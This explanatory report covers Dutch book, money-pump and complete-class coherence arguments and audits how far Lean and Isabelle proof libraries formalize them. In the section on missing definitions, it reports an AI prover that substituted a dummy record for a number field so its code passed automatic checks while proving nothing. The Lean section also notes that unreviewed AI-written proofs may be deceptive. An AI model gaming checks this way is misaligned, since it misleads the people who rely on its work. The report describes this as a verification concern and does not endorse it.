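# Coherence arguments in proof libraries: Dutch books, money pumps and complete-class theorems

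## The three arguments, and what it means to machine-check them

Coherence arguments in decision theory and statistics are meant to show that an agent who violates some axiom about beliefs or preferences can end up with a result that is worse by its own standards. Three kinds are well known. Dutch book arguments are meant to show that degrees of belief should be probabilities, and money-pump arguments that preferences should be transitive and complete. Complete-class theorems, which come from statistics, show that under certain conditions, the decision rules that no other rule improves on are the ones a person with a probability distribution over the possible states of the world would pick. Writers on AI alignment cite all three to support the claim that capable AI systems will have probabilities and utilities.

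A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathematicians keep the checked proofs in proof libraries. Two large ones are Mathlib, for Lean, and the Archive of Formal Proofs, for Isabelle. Searching these libraries is not enough to settle whether a computer has checked the coherence arguments, because only part of each argument is mathematics.

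### Preferences and expected utility

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it also weakly prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, it weakly prefers at least one to the other.

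Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the hard case of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone may have no preference between these outcomes without regarding them as equally good. Such a pair is a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences.

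Expected utility applies when the options are lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a lottery's expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability. If a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 and one in Cardiff has utility 1, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4. If the agent is indifferent between this lottery and a holiday in Bangkok, Bangkok also has utility 3/4.

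John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem about such numbers in 1944. An agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes are complete, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if, for some utility function, the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility as the second. Continuity means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

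This theorem derives a utility function from the four axioms, without involving any bets, trades or losses. Anyone who wants to conclude that agents *should* maximize expected utility must therefore first defend the axioms, and philosophers use money pumps to do that.

### The arguments themselves

A betting quotient is the price at which an agent will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent's quotient is 0.6 for rain tomorrow and also 0.6 for no rain. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for 1.20 in total. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather, and the pair of bets is a Dutch book. The axioms of probability require that quotients lie between 0 and 1, that a certainty gets 1, and that the quotients of two events that exclude each other add up to the quotient for "one or the other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's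 *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if an agent's quotients break any of these axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that quotients that obey the axioms admit no such set. The argument concludes that if an agent's degrees of belief determine which bets it finds fair, its degrees of belief should be probabilities.

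A money pump is a series of choices, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers A to B (an associate professorship at $5,500), B to C (an assistant professorship at $6,000), and C to A. The academic pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. The academic is now back at the first contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

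The story proves little on its own, since an academic who foresaw the later offers could stop early. Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring that the agent pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole decision problem in advance. By that standard he finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. The pump for completeness differs from the others because a preferential gap permits the bad trade without requiring it.

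The complete-class theorem concerns decision rules, which fix in advance what to do given each possible observation. An inspector who tests a few items and then accepts or rejects the batch follows such a rule. A rule's risk function gives its expected loss in each state of the world, here a sound batch and a faulty one. If one rule has risks of 2 and 5 in those states and another has 2 and 4, the first is a poor choice whatever the inspector believes about the batch. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A Bayes decision rule minimizes the average risk over the states, weighted by some prior probability distribution.

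Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that "under some weak conditions" every rule outside the class of Bayes rules has a counterpart inside it whose risk is no greater in any state. If an admissible rule lay outside the class, its counterpart could not have lower risk in any state, so the two would have the same risk function. The admissible rule would then minimize the same average risk and so be a Bayes rule after all. An agent who avoids dominated rules thus acts as though it had a prior, at least where Wald's conditions hold.

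### Theorem, argument and premise

Much of the Dutch book argument lies outside the mathematics. The theorem is about a number for each event and the sums of certain payoffs, and it holds whether or not anybody bets. The argument has two further premises, that an agent with degree of belief *q* in an event finds either side of a bet at price *q* acceptable, and that exposure to a sure loss is a defect of rationality. Philosophers dispute both. An agent can decline to bet, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a bookmaker who reversed the same bets would give the incoherent agent a sure gain.

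A proof cannot show whether an actual person, company or AI system has stable betting quotients and would act on them when offered bets. That is an empirical question, and answering it requires examining the person, company or system.

The argument from the complete-class theorem is almost entirely mathematics, but it assumes that losses are real numbers. Any two real numbers are comparable, so the theorem already assumes a form of completeness and can't be used to argue for it. By contrast, verifying that a money pump leaves the agent worse off takes only a few lines once someone has written down the offers, the preferences and a rule for choosing among the offers. The controversy is over the rule for choosing. Gustafsson relies for most of his book on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what can still be reached from a choice point matters to the choice there. An agent who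 sticks to an earlier plan violates this principle. His conclusion is also about what rationality requires, and the claim that advanced AI systems will meet that requirement needs separate evidence.

A machine check can therefore cover the theorem and never the whole argument. For money pumps somebody must first decide what the theorem is.

### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to distinguish the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". The kernel checks only validity. When it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

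The Lean manual describes ways a machine-checked proof can mislead. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, but a command that lists every axiom behind the theorem will expose it. A tool called comparator is meant for proofs that may be deceptive, which the manual says include AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. It builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one a person wrote down beforehand. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

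Trusting the kernel carries some risk. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, links to a postmortem from August 2026 of a bug that affected the kernel's soundness. Programmers can guard against such bugs by writing other versions of the kernel and comparing their results. There is no comparable safeguard for the meaning of a statement, so people have to read the statement to check it.

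"Preferences are transitive" makes a good test case. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, and wrote the hypothesis like this:

`transitive : ∀ p q r : Lottery X, pref p q → pref q r → pref p r`

This line means that for all lotteries p, q and r over the set of outcomes X, if `pref p q` and `pref q r` hold, then `pref p r` holds. A reader takes `pref p q` to mean that the agent considers p at least as good as q, but the kernel treats `pref` as an arbitrary relation. A proof that uses this line would still go through if `pref` meant "has at least as many possible prizes as". Mathlib defines the same property, `IsTrans`, for any relation on any type. Li motivates the assumption in the accompanying prose by remarking that transitivity rules out cycles that would expose an agent to money pumps, but the Lean line simply assumes transitivity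 and contains no trades.

The English sentence "preferences are transitive" can refer to weak or strict preference. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each of those pairs, but strictly prefers three lumps to one. This person's weak preference is not transitive, because one lump is at least as good as two, and two at least as good as three, yet one is not at least as good as three. Their strict preference is trivially transitive, because they have only one strict preference and there is no second one to combine it with. A formal statement has to specify one of the two readings, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

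Definitions can also assume more than their names suggest. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for computational economics. Its definition of a preference, `IsPreference`, requires a relation to be reflexive, transitive and total (the code's word for complete). This is sensible for economics, where completeness is a routine assumption, but it is the wrong definition for the dispute about money pumps, because it implies that an agent with a preferential gap has no preferences at all.

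### Why the definitions matter

AI systems now write much of this code, and they build on what the libraries already hold. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found, with the company's model Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof at roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed it the next day. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, two independent tools confirmed that the proposition in the code matched Mathlib's existing standard definition of the hypothesis, so people had to trust only that short definition.

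Formalization goes less well when the library lacks the necessary definitions. *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for AI theorem provers, had to leave out some geometry problems that could not yet be stated in Lean because Mathlib lacks the concepts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a worse outcome when its AI system tried to formalize a proof that depends on number theory absent from Mathlib. The system substituted a dummy record for a number field, one of the proof's central objects, and the resulting code passed the automatic checks but proved nothing about number fields.

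Garg (2026), who describes a separate library also called *EconCSLib*, thinks formalization errors are most common when people translate a paper's claims into Lean, and hopes that AI provers will use the library to find new results in economics. Bei and colleagues likewise observe that each choice of definition becomes an input to later proofs. This is a particular risk for the coherence arguments, because people cite them for conclusions about how advanced AI will behave and because their disputed assumptions are easy to put into a definition. A prover could use `IsPreference` to prove in one line that every agent's preferences are complete, and the kernel would accept the proof.

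## What a search of the proof libraries finds

As of September 2026, a search of the proof libraries finds results closely related to the three coherence arguments but no direct formalization of any of them. The closest is Doty's *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (2026), which contains an Isabelle proof about guaranteed profits in betting markets. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle, and Li proved it in Lean, but both proofs assume the axioms that philosophers use money pumps to defend. The search is much more conclusive for some libraries than for others.

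### Where the search looked

The best-documented place to look is Lean Pool, an archive of Lean proofs that AI agents maintain. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, lists the titles of all 211 projects it held on 21 September 2026, and a search of those titles found none of the three arguments. No title contains "Dutch book", "betting", "arbitrage", "money pump", "preference", "utility", "complete class", "admissible" or "Bayes". Looser terms produce only false matches. "Pump" matches the pumping lemma, a result about formal grammars, and "coherent" matches a project in combinatorics. "Complete" matches theorems in logic and ring theory, and "prior" matches a theorem about communication channels, where a prior is a distribution of inputs.

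A search of titles can miss relevant results. The 211 projects have 837 registered main results and 193,862 declarations, so a short Dutch book lemma could be part of a project about something else. Lean Pool also leaves out some existing Lean work. Li published a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem sixteen months before the list was drawn up, but no title on the list mentions it.

The list is even weaker evidence about money pumps, because the archive screens out small projects. Its maintainers removed a project on numerical methods because it fell below the minimum size, and another on special numbers because the material was too close to a textbook exercise. A money pump takes a few lines once its definitions are in place, so a correct formalization might well be excluded for the same reasons.

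A search for "Dutch book" in the titles of the Archive of Formal Proofs would miss Doty's entry, because Doty uses the language of finance and calls a strategy with a guaranteed profit an arbitrage strategy. Doty cites earlier work on the Dutch book theorem by de Finetti, Ramsey, Kemeny and Lehman, whose proofs are all on paper. He cites no machine-checked proof of the theorem, which suggests that he knew of none in February 2026.

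That is only weak evidence, because authors sometimes overlook formalizations in other proof languages. Parsert and Kaliszyk first published their Isabelle proof in 2018 (the current document dates from February 2026). Li's paper on the same theorem lists 32 references but does not cite their proof.

Economics libraries might also contain coherence theorems, but two of them have used the name EconCSLib, which has caused some confusion. Garg's is now called AppliedModelingLib, while Bei and colleagues' is still called EconCSLib. Garg's library has one folder for each formalized paper, so a theorem may be filed under a paper's title instead of its own name. In Bei and colleagues' library, `IsPreference` requires completeness, so it can't be used to state a money pump against preferential gaps. It is still unclear whether either library contains a coherence theorem.

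It is also unknown whether the libraries of Rocq, Mizar, Metamath and HOL Light contain a Dutch book theorem, which is a weaker claim than saying that none was found. Each of these proof assistants has its own library, so neither a Lean catalogue nor an Isabelle entry is evidence about what they contain. A Dutch book theorem could be in any of them under a name like "no arbitrage", or as a worked example next to a theorem on linear inequalities.

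### The status of six results

The three arguments rest on at least six separate theorems. The Dutch book argument has a static theorem about bets placed at one time and another about how betting quotients should change when evidence comes in. Money pumps against cyclic preferences and against incomplete preferences need different definitions. The complete-class theorem has a finite version, for problems with finitely many states and actions, and general versions like Wald's. The search found none of the six, so each row gives the closest formalization in Isabelle or Lean and what someone would have to add to it.

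| Result | Nearest formal result | Library and date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static Dutch book theorem | Doty's equivalence between arbitrage strategies and inequalities that hold for every probability function | Archive of Formal Proofs, February 2026 | The step from "these quotients are not probabilities" to "some set of bets at these quotients loses for certain" |
| Dutch book for updating | The same entry, in which all orders in a strategy are matched at once | Archive of Formal Proofs, February 2026 | Bets at two different times, and a rule for revising quotients on new evidence |
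| Money pump for transitivity | Li's lemma that strict preference is transitive and that nothing is strictly better than itself | Separate Lean repository, May 2025 | Offers, payments and a rule for choosing among offers |
| Money pump for completeness | None; the two utility theorems assume completeness | Archive of Formal Proofs, 2018; separate Lean repository, May 2025 | A preference relation that allows gaps, a decision tree and a rule for choosing |
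| Finite complete-class theorem | Definitions of risk | Mathlib, 2026 | A proof that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior |
| General complete-class theorem | The same definitions | Mathlib, 2026 | The same proof for infinite problems, with the conditions it needs |

Li's lemma is closer to a money pump argument than it looks. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then transitivity of strict preference makes A strictly better than A, which the lemma excludes. So the Lean code contains the fact that a preference cycle violates the axioms. But it has nothing about the cycle losing the agent money, which is what a money pump argument is meant to show.

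### The utility theorem in Isabelle

Parsert and Kaliszyk represent a lottery as a probability mass function, an object from Isabelle's probability library that assigns each outcome its probability. A mixture of lotteries p and q with weight α is the lottery in which you play p with probability α and q otherwise. Preferences are a relation between lotteries. The theorem assumes that this relation is a "rational preference", independent and continuous. A rational preference is one that is complete and transitive, and its definition comes from an earlier Isabelle entry on welfare economics.

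The proof builds the utility function directly. Since there are finitely many outcomes, there is a best one and a worst one. By continuity, for every lottery p there is a weight α, taken as the utility of p, such that the agent is indifferent between p and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between the best and worst outcomes, every lottery gets utility 1. Parsert and Kaliszyk then show that the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, and that the utility of a lottery is the expected value of the utilities of its outcomes.

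The construction needs completeness at its first step. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes and ranks both above everything else. Neither is at least as good as the other, so no outcome is at least as good as all the rest. The set that the code calls `best` is then empty, and the construction cannot begin. Extending the entry to agents with gaps would require a different construction, not just a weaker hypothesis.

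The Isabelle theorem also includes the converse, that if some utility function represents the preferences, then the preferences satisfy all three hypotheses. This half gets less attention, but it is a useful test of the definitions because it rules out a mistake in the axioms that would make ordinary expected-utility agents violate them.

### The utility theorem in Lean

Li represents a lottery more concretely, as a function from a finite set of outcomes to the real numbers whose values are non-negative and add up to 1. Li defines a preference relation as a Lean structure containing the relation and proofs that it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. An incomplete relation cannot form such a structure, so anyone formalizing a money-pump argument for completeness would have to start from a weaker one. Parsert and Kaliszyk define the relation separately from its properties,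 so in Isabelle one can take any relation, complete or not, and check which properties it has.

Li constructs the utility function in much the same way as in Isabelle but changes the continuity axiom, and as printed in the May 2025 paper, the change has a drastic consequence. Parsert and Kaliszyk keep the standard axiom, under which any lottery q ranked between p and r, ties included, is exactly as good as some mixture of the two. Li's version applies only when p is also strictly better than r. It requires one mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q and another to be strictly worse, both with weights strictly between 0 and 1.

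This version allows q to be the same lottery as p. In one of Li's examples, an agent prefers a holiday in Paris to one in a remote village. If p and q are both Paris for certain and r is the village, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than Paris for certain. This contradicts the independence axiom, which implies that Paris for certain is strictly better than any such gamble. Li proves that implication as one of the paper's first claims.

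The contradiction arises whenever an agent strictly prefers anything to anything else. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the axioms as printed, and a constant utility function represents its preferences. The theorem remains true, and a Lean proof of it can be valid, but it applies to no agent of interest. A small change would fix this by applying the axiom only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r. Later versions of the code may already include it.

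Li presents the changed continuity axiom as more precise than the classical one and says it avoids trivial mixtures at the boundary, but those boundary cases cause the problem. Li proves that the paper's independence axiom is equivalent to the classical one, but compares the continuity axioms only in prose. Li also reports checking that expected-utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for that check proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity for the Paris example would have failed at once, and the second half of the Isabelle theorem can catch this kind of failure.

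The Isabelle entry has a much smaller problem of the same kind. Its theorem `is_linear` is supposed to show that the utility function is linear, but it states only that for any two lotteries and any weight, there exists some function u whose value at the mixture is the weighted average of its values at the two lotteries. The zero function satisfies this whatever the agent's preferences are. The problem is harmless because an earlier lemma proves linearity for the actual utility function and the main theorem is stated correctly, but a reader who relied on the name `is_linear` would be misled about what the theorem proves.

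Li's paper also contains Lean code about AI alignment, and this code differs more from its description. One statement concerns reward models, which learn from human comparisons what outputs people prefer. According to the statement, a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a non-empty set of comparisons in which no pair is ranked in both directions. Li describes such properties as proved, but in the printed code the statement begins with the keyword `axiom`, which tells Lean to accept it without a proof.

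The statement is also false in general. The code gives each reward model a preference relation that follows its utilities by default, but a user may replace this relation with any other. A user can therefore construct a model that fits a single comparison and has no other preferences, not even that a lottery is at least as good as itself. That model meets every condition in the statement, but its preferences are not complete. The code is not a machine-checked proof that trained systems have coherent preferences.

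Li mentions money pumps only once in the paper's main text, to motivate transitivity. Neither utility theorem's statement includes an offer, a payment or a second choice.

### Theorems with misleading names

Bruno de Finetti was one of the founders of the Dutch book argument, but "de Finetti's theorem" usually means a theorem he proved about random sequences, which involves no bets. Freer (2026) formalized that theorem in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*.

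A sequence of random events is exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. In three exchangeable coin tosses, for example, heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti's theorem is that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins and then tossed that same coin forever. Once the bias is known, the tosses are independent. The theorem matters a great deal to Bayesian statistics, but it assumes a probability distribution, whereas the Dutch book argument is meant to show that a person's degrees of belief should form one.

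Freer's library has more than 42,000 lines of Lean and contains three different proofs, one for a very general class of random variables and two for real-valued ones with finite variance. Freer finished it in three months with extensive help from Claude and GPT models, and made all three proofs pass through the same final step as a check on one another. The finite Dutch book theorem needs far less machinery, so if it is missing from Lean, the most likely reason is that nobody has taken the trouble to formalize it.

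The same caution applies to "decision rules". Lean Pool has a project based on Nikolai Chentsov's book *Statistical Decision Rules and Optimal Inference*. The project concerns a uniqueness theorem in information geometry, about ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. It does not cover complete-class theorems or which decision rules are admissible.

### The tools already available

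Much of the harder mathematics behind the Dutch book and complete-class theorems is already in the libraries. Both theorems rely on separation, the fact that a hyperplane can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. In the Dutch book case, an agent's betting quotients are the coordinates of a point, and the quotients that obey the probability axioms form a convex set. If the agent's point lies outside the set, a hyperplane separates the two, and its direction gives the bookmaker's stake on each event. Mathlib has several of these separation theorems, as versions of the Hahn–Banach theorem.

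When there are only finitely many events and possible worlds, the Dutch book theorem can be proved with linear algebra. By Farkas' lemma, either a finite system of linear inequalities has a solution, or suitable multiples of the inequalities add up to a contradiction. For the Dutch book theorem, a solution is a probability distribution that matches the agent's betting quotients, and the multiples are the stakes of a Dutch book. Lean Pool includes Martin Dvorak and Vladimir Kolmogorov's formalization of several versions of the lemma and of linear-programming duality. Ilin lists a second project on finite linear-programming duality and the cones generated by finitely many vectors.

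Linear programming duality could be used to prove how much an incoherent agent stands to lose, as well as that it can lose something. A bookmaker who looks for the largest guaranteed profit, with some limit on the stakes, is solving a linear program. The dual program measures how far the agent's betting quotients are from the nearest probability distribution, and by duality the two programs have the same optimal value.

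Lean Pool has two further results that would help prove the finite complete-class theorem. One is the main theorem of polytopes, which states that the convex hulls of finitely many points are exactly the bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. If an inspector can choose at random among finitely many decision rules, the available risk functions form such a region. The other is the existence of Nash equilibria in finite games. This yields a minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games by a short argument, because each player's equilibrium strategy in such a game secures the best result they can guarantee. No title on Ilin's list contains the word "minimax", so somebody would still have to write out that argument.

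Mathlib also contains the theorem that every partial order extends to a total order. It shows that the gaps in an agent's incomplete preferences can always be filled without reversing any existing preference. The Mathlib version does not allow ties between different options, so one would first have to group together all the options between which the agent is indifferent. The theorem does not show that an agent must fill its gaps or that it loses anything by leaving them open, so a money-pump argument for completeness has to show that by other means.

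Isabelle has some of the definitions that a Dutch book theorem would need. Doty's entry defines a bet as a proposition with a price, a strategy as a list of purchases and sales, and the strategy's payoff for each way the world might turn out. It also defines a strategy's minimum payoff over these possibilities and proves that the minimum always exists. Parsert and Kaliszyk define lotteries and mixtures and prove dozens of lemmas about them.

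The libraries have the least material on money pumps, although the mathematics there is the easiest. A money pump requires a decision tree and an agent with preferences over the endpoints and a rule for choosing at each point along the way. Lean Pool has two projects with similar elements, since both involve sequences of moves and strategies for playing them. One is on combinatorial games in which the player who makes the last move loses, and the other is on Borel determinacy, a theorem about infinite two-player games. But a player in these games only wins or loses, so they can't represent a preference cycle or a preferential gap, and neither project makes players pay to change course.

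## The Dutch book theorem and its closest machine-checked relative

The Dutch book theorem needs only finite sums and one fact about convex sets, so a machine-checked proof should not be hard to produce. Two existing formal proofs come close. Doty's Isabelle entry is about bets and sure losses, but it treats one betting strategy at a time and does not construct the probability distribution that the theorem guarantees. A Lean theorem about asset prices does give the distribution, but its author did not state it for bets.

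### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many possible states of the world, and an agent has betting quotients q₁, …, qₙ for the events A₁, …, Aₙ. The stake sᵢ is the number of unit bets on Aᵢ that the agent buys. It can be any real number, and a negative stake means that the agent sells. Write 1[Aᵢ] for the quantity that is 1 in the states where Aᵢ happens and 0 in the others. The agent's total gain is then

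s₁(1[A₁] − q₁) + … + sₙ(1[Aₙ] − qₙ).

The theorem is that exactly one of these two things is true:

- Some choice of stakes makes the total negative in every state.
- Some probability distribution P over the states has P(Aᵢ) = qᵢ for every i.

The proof represents each state by its list of truth values, which is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The convex hull of these points consists of all their weighted averages. If the weights are the probabilities of the states, the i-th coordinate of the average is P(Aᵢ). So the point q = (q₁, …, qₙ) lies in the hull exactly when some probability distribution matches all the quotients.

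Now suppose q lies outside the hull. Let c be the point of the hull closest to q, and let the stakes be s = q − c. For any point v in the hull, s·(v − c) is at most zero, because otherwise a small step from c towards v would lead closer to q. This means that the hyperplane through c at right angles to s separates q from the hull. In a state with truth values v, the agent's gain is

s·(v − q) = s·(v − c) − |s|²,

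so the agent loses at least |s|², the squared distance from q to the hull, in every state.

The two alternatives cannot both hold. If P matches the quotients, every bet has an expected gain of zero under P, and so does any combination of bets. But a combination whose total gain was negative in every state would have a negative expected gain.

For the agent with a quotient of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the truth-value points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the line segment between them. The closest point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which gives stakes of 0.1 on each event and a sure loss of 0.02. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the familiar Dutch book, in which the agent buys both bets for a total of 1.20 and gets back 1. If the quotients were both 0.4, the stakes would be −0.1, and the agent would lose by selling both bets.

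If an agent has a quotient for *every* event, the proof doesn't require geometry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, any violation of the axioms involves at most three quotients, and one can write down the losing bets directly. Suppose two mutually exclusive events have quotients of 0.3 and 0.4, but "one or the other" has 0.6. The agent buys the two separate bets for 0.70 and sells the combined bet for 0.60. The payouts cancel in every state, so the agent loses 0.10. The geometric proof is needed when an agent has quotients for only some events, because the axioms may not relate those events directly.

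According to the encyclopedia, Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a bookmaker could exploit someone who violates the axioms. De Finetti set out the theorem in a 1931 memoir. Albanese's *Constructive Probability* (2026), a monograph on mathematical finance and machine learning, describes the memoir as an argument about combinations of bets. Kemeny and Lehman's 1955 converse is the part of the theorem that rules out both alternatives holding at once. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) combines the theorem and its converse into a single mathematical premise, as the two-way statement above does.

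### Doty's betting market

Doty models a market in which people trade bets on any logical combination of propositions. The entry is dated 12 January 2026 on its page and 3 February in the released document. Doty replaces the states in the theorem above with possibility functions, which make each sentence true or false. A possibility function must make every provable sentence true, the contradiction false, and at least one of φ and not-φ true. If it makes both φ and "φ implies ψ" true, it must also make ψ true. Doty proves that these functions correspond exactly to maximally consistent sets of sentences, which are consistent sets that become inconsistent if any other sentence is added.

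Doty's strategies list purchases as `bids` and sales as `asks`. Each order is for one unit bet at its own price, so a bid is a stake of 1 and an ask is a stake of −1. A trader who wants a stake of 3 lists the same bid three times. In the payoff function, a bid contributes 1 minus its price if the sentence is true, and minus its price if the sentence is false. An ask at the same price contributes the opposite amount.

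In Doty's example, A is the proposition that the NASDAQ will go up 1% by Friday, and B is the proposition that the S&P 500 will. A bet on a proposition pays $1 if it is true. Someone is selling a bet on A for $0.40 and a bet on B for $0.50, while buyers are offering $0.30 for a bet on "A and B" and $0.70 for a bet on "A or B". An arbitrageur accepts all four offers, paying $0.90 and collecting $1.00. If A and B are both true, the arbitrageur wins $2 and owes $2. If only one is true, the arbitrageur wins $1 and owes $1, and if neither is, no bet pays. The profit is $0.10 in every case.

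No two of these four propositions exclude each other, so the additivity axiom does not apply directly to their prices. The prices are still inconsistent, because every probability function satisfies P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), and here the two sides are 0.90 and 1.00. The geometric proof is useful for partial lists of quotients like this one.

Doty also connects betting to MaxSAT, the problem of finding how many sentences on a list can be true together. Selling a bet on φ at price p has the same payoff as buying a bet on not-φ at price 1 − p, so one can convert every purchase into a sale. In the example, the arbitrageur in effect sells bets on not-A for $0.60, not-B for $0.50, "A and B" for $0.30 and "A or B" for $0.70, which brings in $2.10. The arbitrageur owes the most when the most sentences are true. However the indices move, exactly two are true, so the arbitrageur owes $2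 and keeps $0.10. For longer lists, the maximum number of true sentences is much harder to find. Doty notes that the resulting problems are coNP-hard and concludes that nobody should expect to check coherence reliably by hand.

The theorem closest to the Dutch book tradition is `coherence_correspondence`. It states that a strategy's largest possible payoff is negative if and only if every probability function P satisfies an inequality that rearranges to

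(sum over bids of P(bet) − price) + (sum over asks of price − P(bet)) < 0.

The left side is the strategy's expected payoff under P. So a strategy loses for certain exactly when its expected payoff is negative under every probability function. Doty calls such a strategy incoherent, but philosophers usually apply that word to the agent's quotients.

This is easy to see with finitely many possibilities. Each possibility function is a probability function that assigns only 0 and 1, so if every probability function gives a negative expectation, the strategy loses in every possibility. Conversely, if the strategy loses in every possibility, its expectation is an average of negative numbers and is therefore negative. Doty's logics can have infinitely many possibilities, in which case he must also show that a largest payoff exists. It does, because the number of winning bets is a whole number no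 greater than the length of the list. The file uses lemmas imported from an earlier theory to get from 0-or-1 functions to all probability functions.

### One probability for every strategy

If no strategy at an agent's quotients is certain to lose, Doty's theorem guarantees that each strategy has a non-negative expected payoff under some probability function, which may differ between strategies. Under the same condition, de Finetti's theorem guarantees a *single* probability function that matches all the quotients, so every strategy at those quotients has an expected payoff of zero.

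The agent with two quotients of 0.6 shows why one cannot simply swap the order of "for every strategy" and "some probability function". Among strategies with a single order, buying the bet on rain has a non-negative expected payoff if P(rain) is at least 0.6, and buying the bet on no rain has one if P(rain) is at most 0.4. Each purchase therefore has a non-negative expected payoff under some probability function, but no single function gives this result for both. The sure loss appears only when a strategy combines the two bets, so a proof of de Finetti's theorem has to use such combinations, as the separation argument does.

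*Theory Arbitrage_Probability_Correspondence*, the Isabelle file behind Doty's entry, has no theorem that takes this step. Its main results all concern a strategy that someone has already chosen. Doty doesn't claim more than that, and he expressly disclaims the thesis that rational agents ought to have probabilistic beliefs. His early 2023 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, on Suppes' theorem and on a calculus for probability inequalities, probably don't contain the step either, since the lemmas that the 2026 file imports are about inequalities that hold for all probability functions, or for all those that take only the values 0 and 1.

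Parts of the Dutch book theorem would nevertheless be easy to prove from Doty's definitions. Kemeny and Lehman's converse follows from `coherence_correspondence` in a few lines. If P matches the agent's quotients, any strategy at those quotients has an expected payoff of zero under P, so it is not certain to lose. The theorem for an agent with a quotient for every sentence would also take little work to add, because one could enter each of the encyclopedia's losing combinations as a strategy and compute its payoff. The general theorem, for any finite list of sentences, would take new work.

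### What a formal statement has to settle

One choice is whether the agent bets on sets of states or on sentences. If events are sets, two sentences that are true in the same states are the same event, so the agent must have the same betting quotient for both. A real person may fail to notice that two complicated sentences are equivalent and price them differently, a mistake that Doty's version can represent but a theorem about sets cannot.

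Assigning probabilities to sentences raises a different difficulty, because somebody has to decide which sentences count as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F then something has F". This is not a tautology of propositional logic, so an agent can obey axioms that require probability 1 only for tautologies and still lose for certain by betting against it. Requiring probability 1 for all truths of logic fixes this example but not "nothing is both red and green all over", which is not a truth of logic. Doty's theorems hold for any logic that satisfies his conditions, so a user can add such principles as axioms. Until then, a surface that is red and green all over counts as possible in the entry, and a bet against the principle does not count as a sure loss.

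The proof above works even with infinitely many states, as long as there are finitely many bets, because n bets can turn out in at most 2ⁿ ways. Infinite sets of bets raise separate questions, and Kemeny and Lehman excluded them.

The geometric proof produces real stakes, while Doty's lists allow only whole numbers. This difference doesn't matter for sure losses. If some real stakes lose in each of finitely many outcomes, the smallest loss is positive, so rational stakes close enough to the originals also lose in every outcome. Multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers. Someone formalizing the theorem in Isabelle could therefore prove separation with real stakes and still state the result in Doty's terms.

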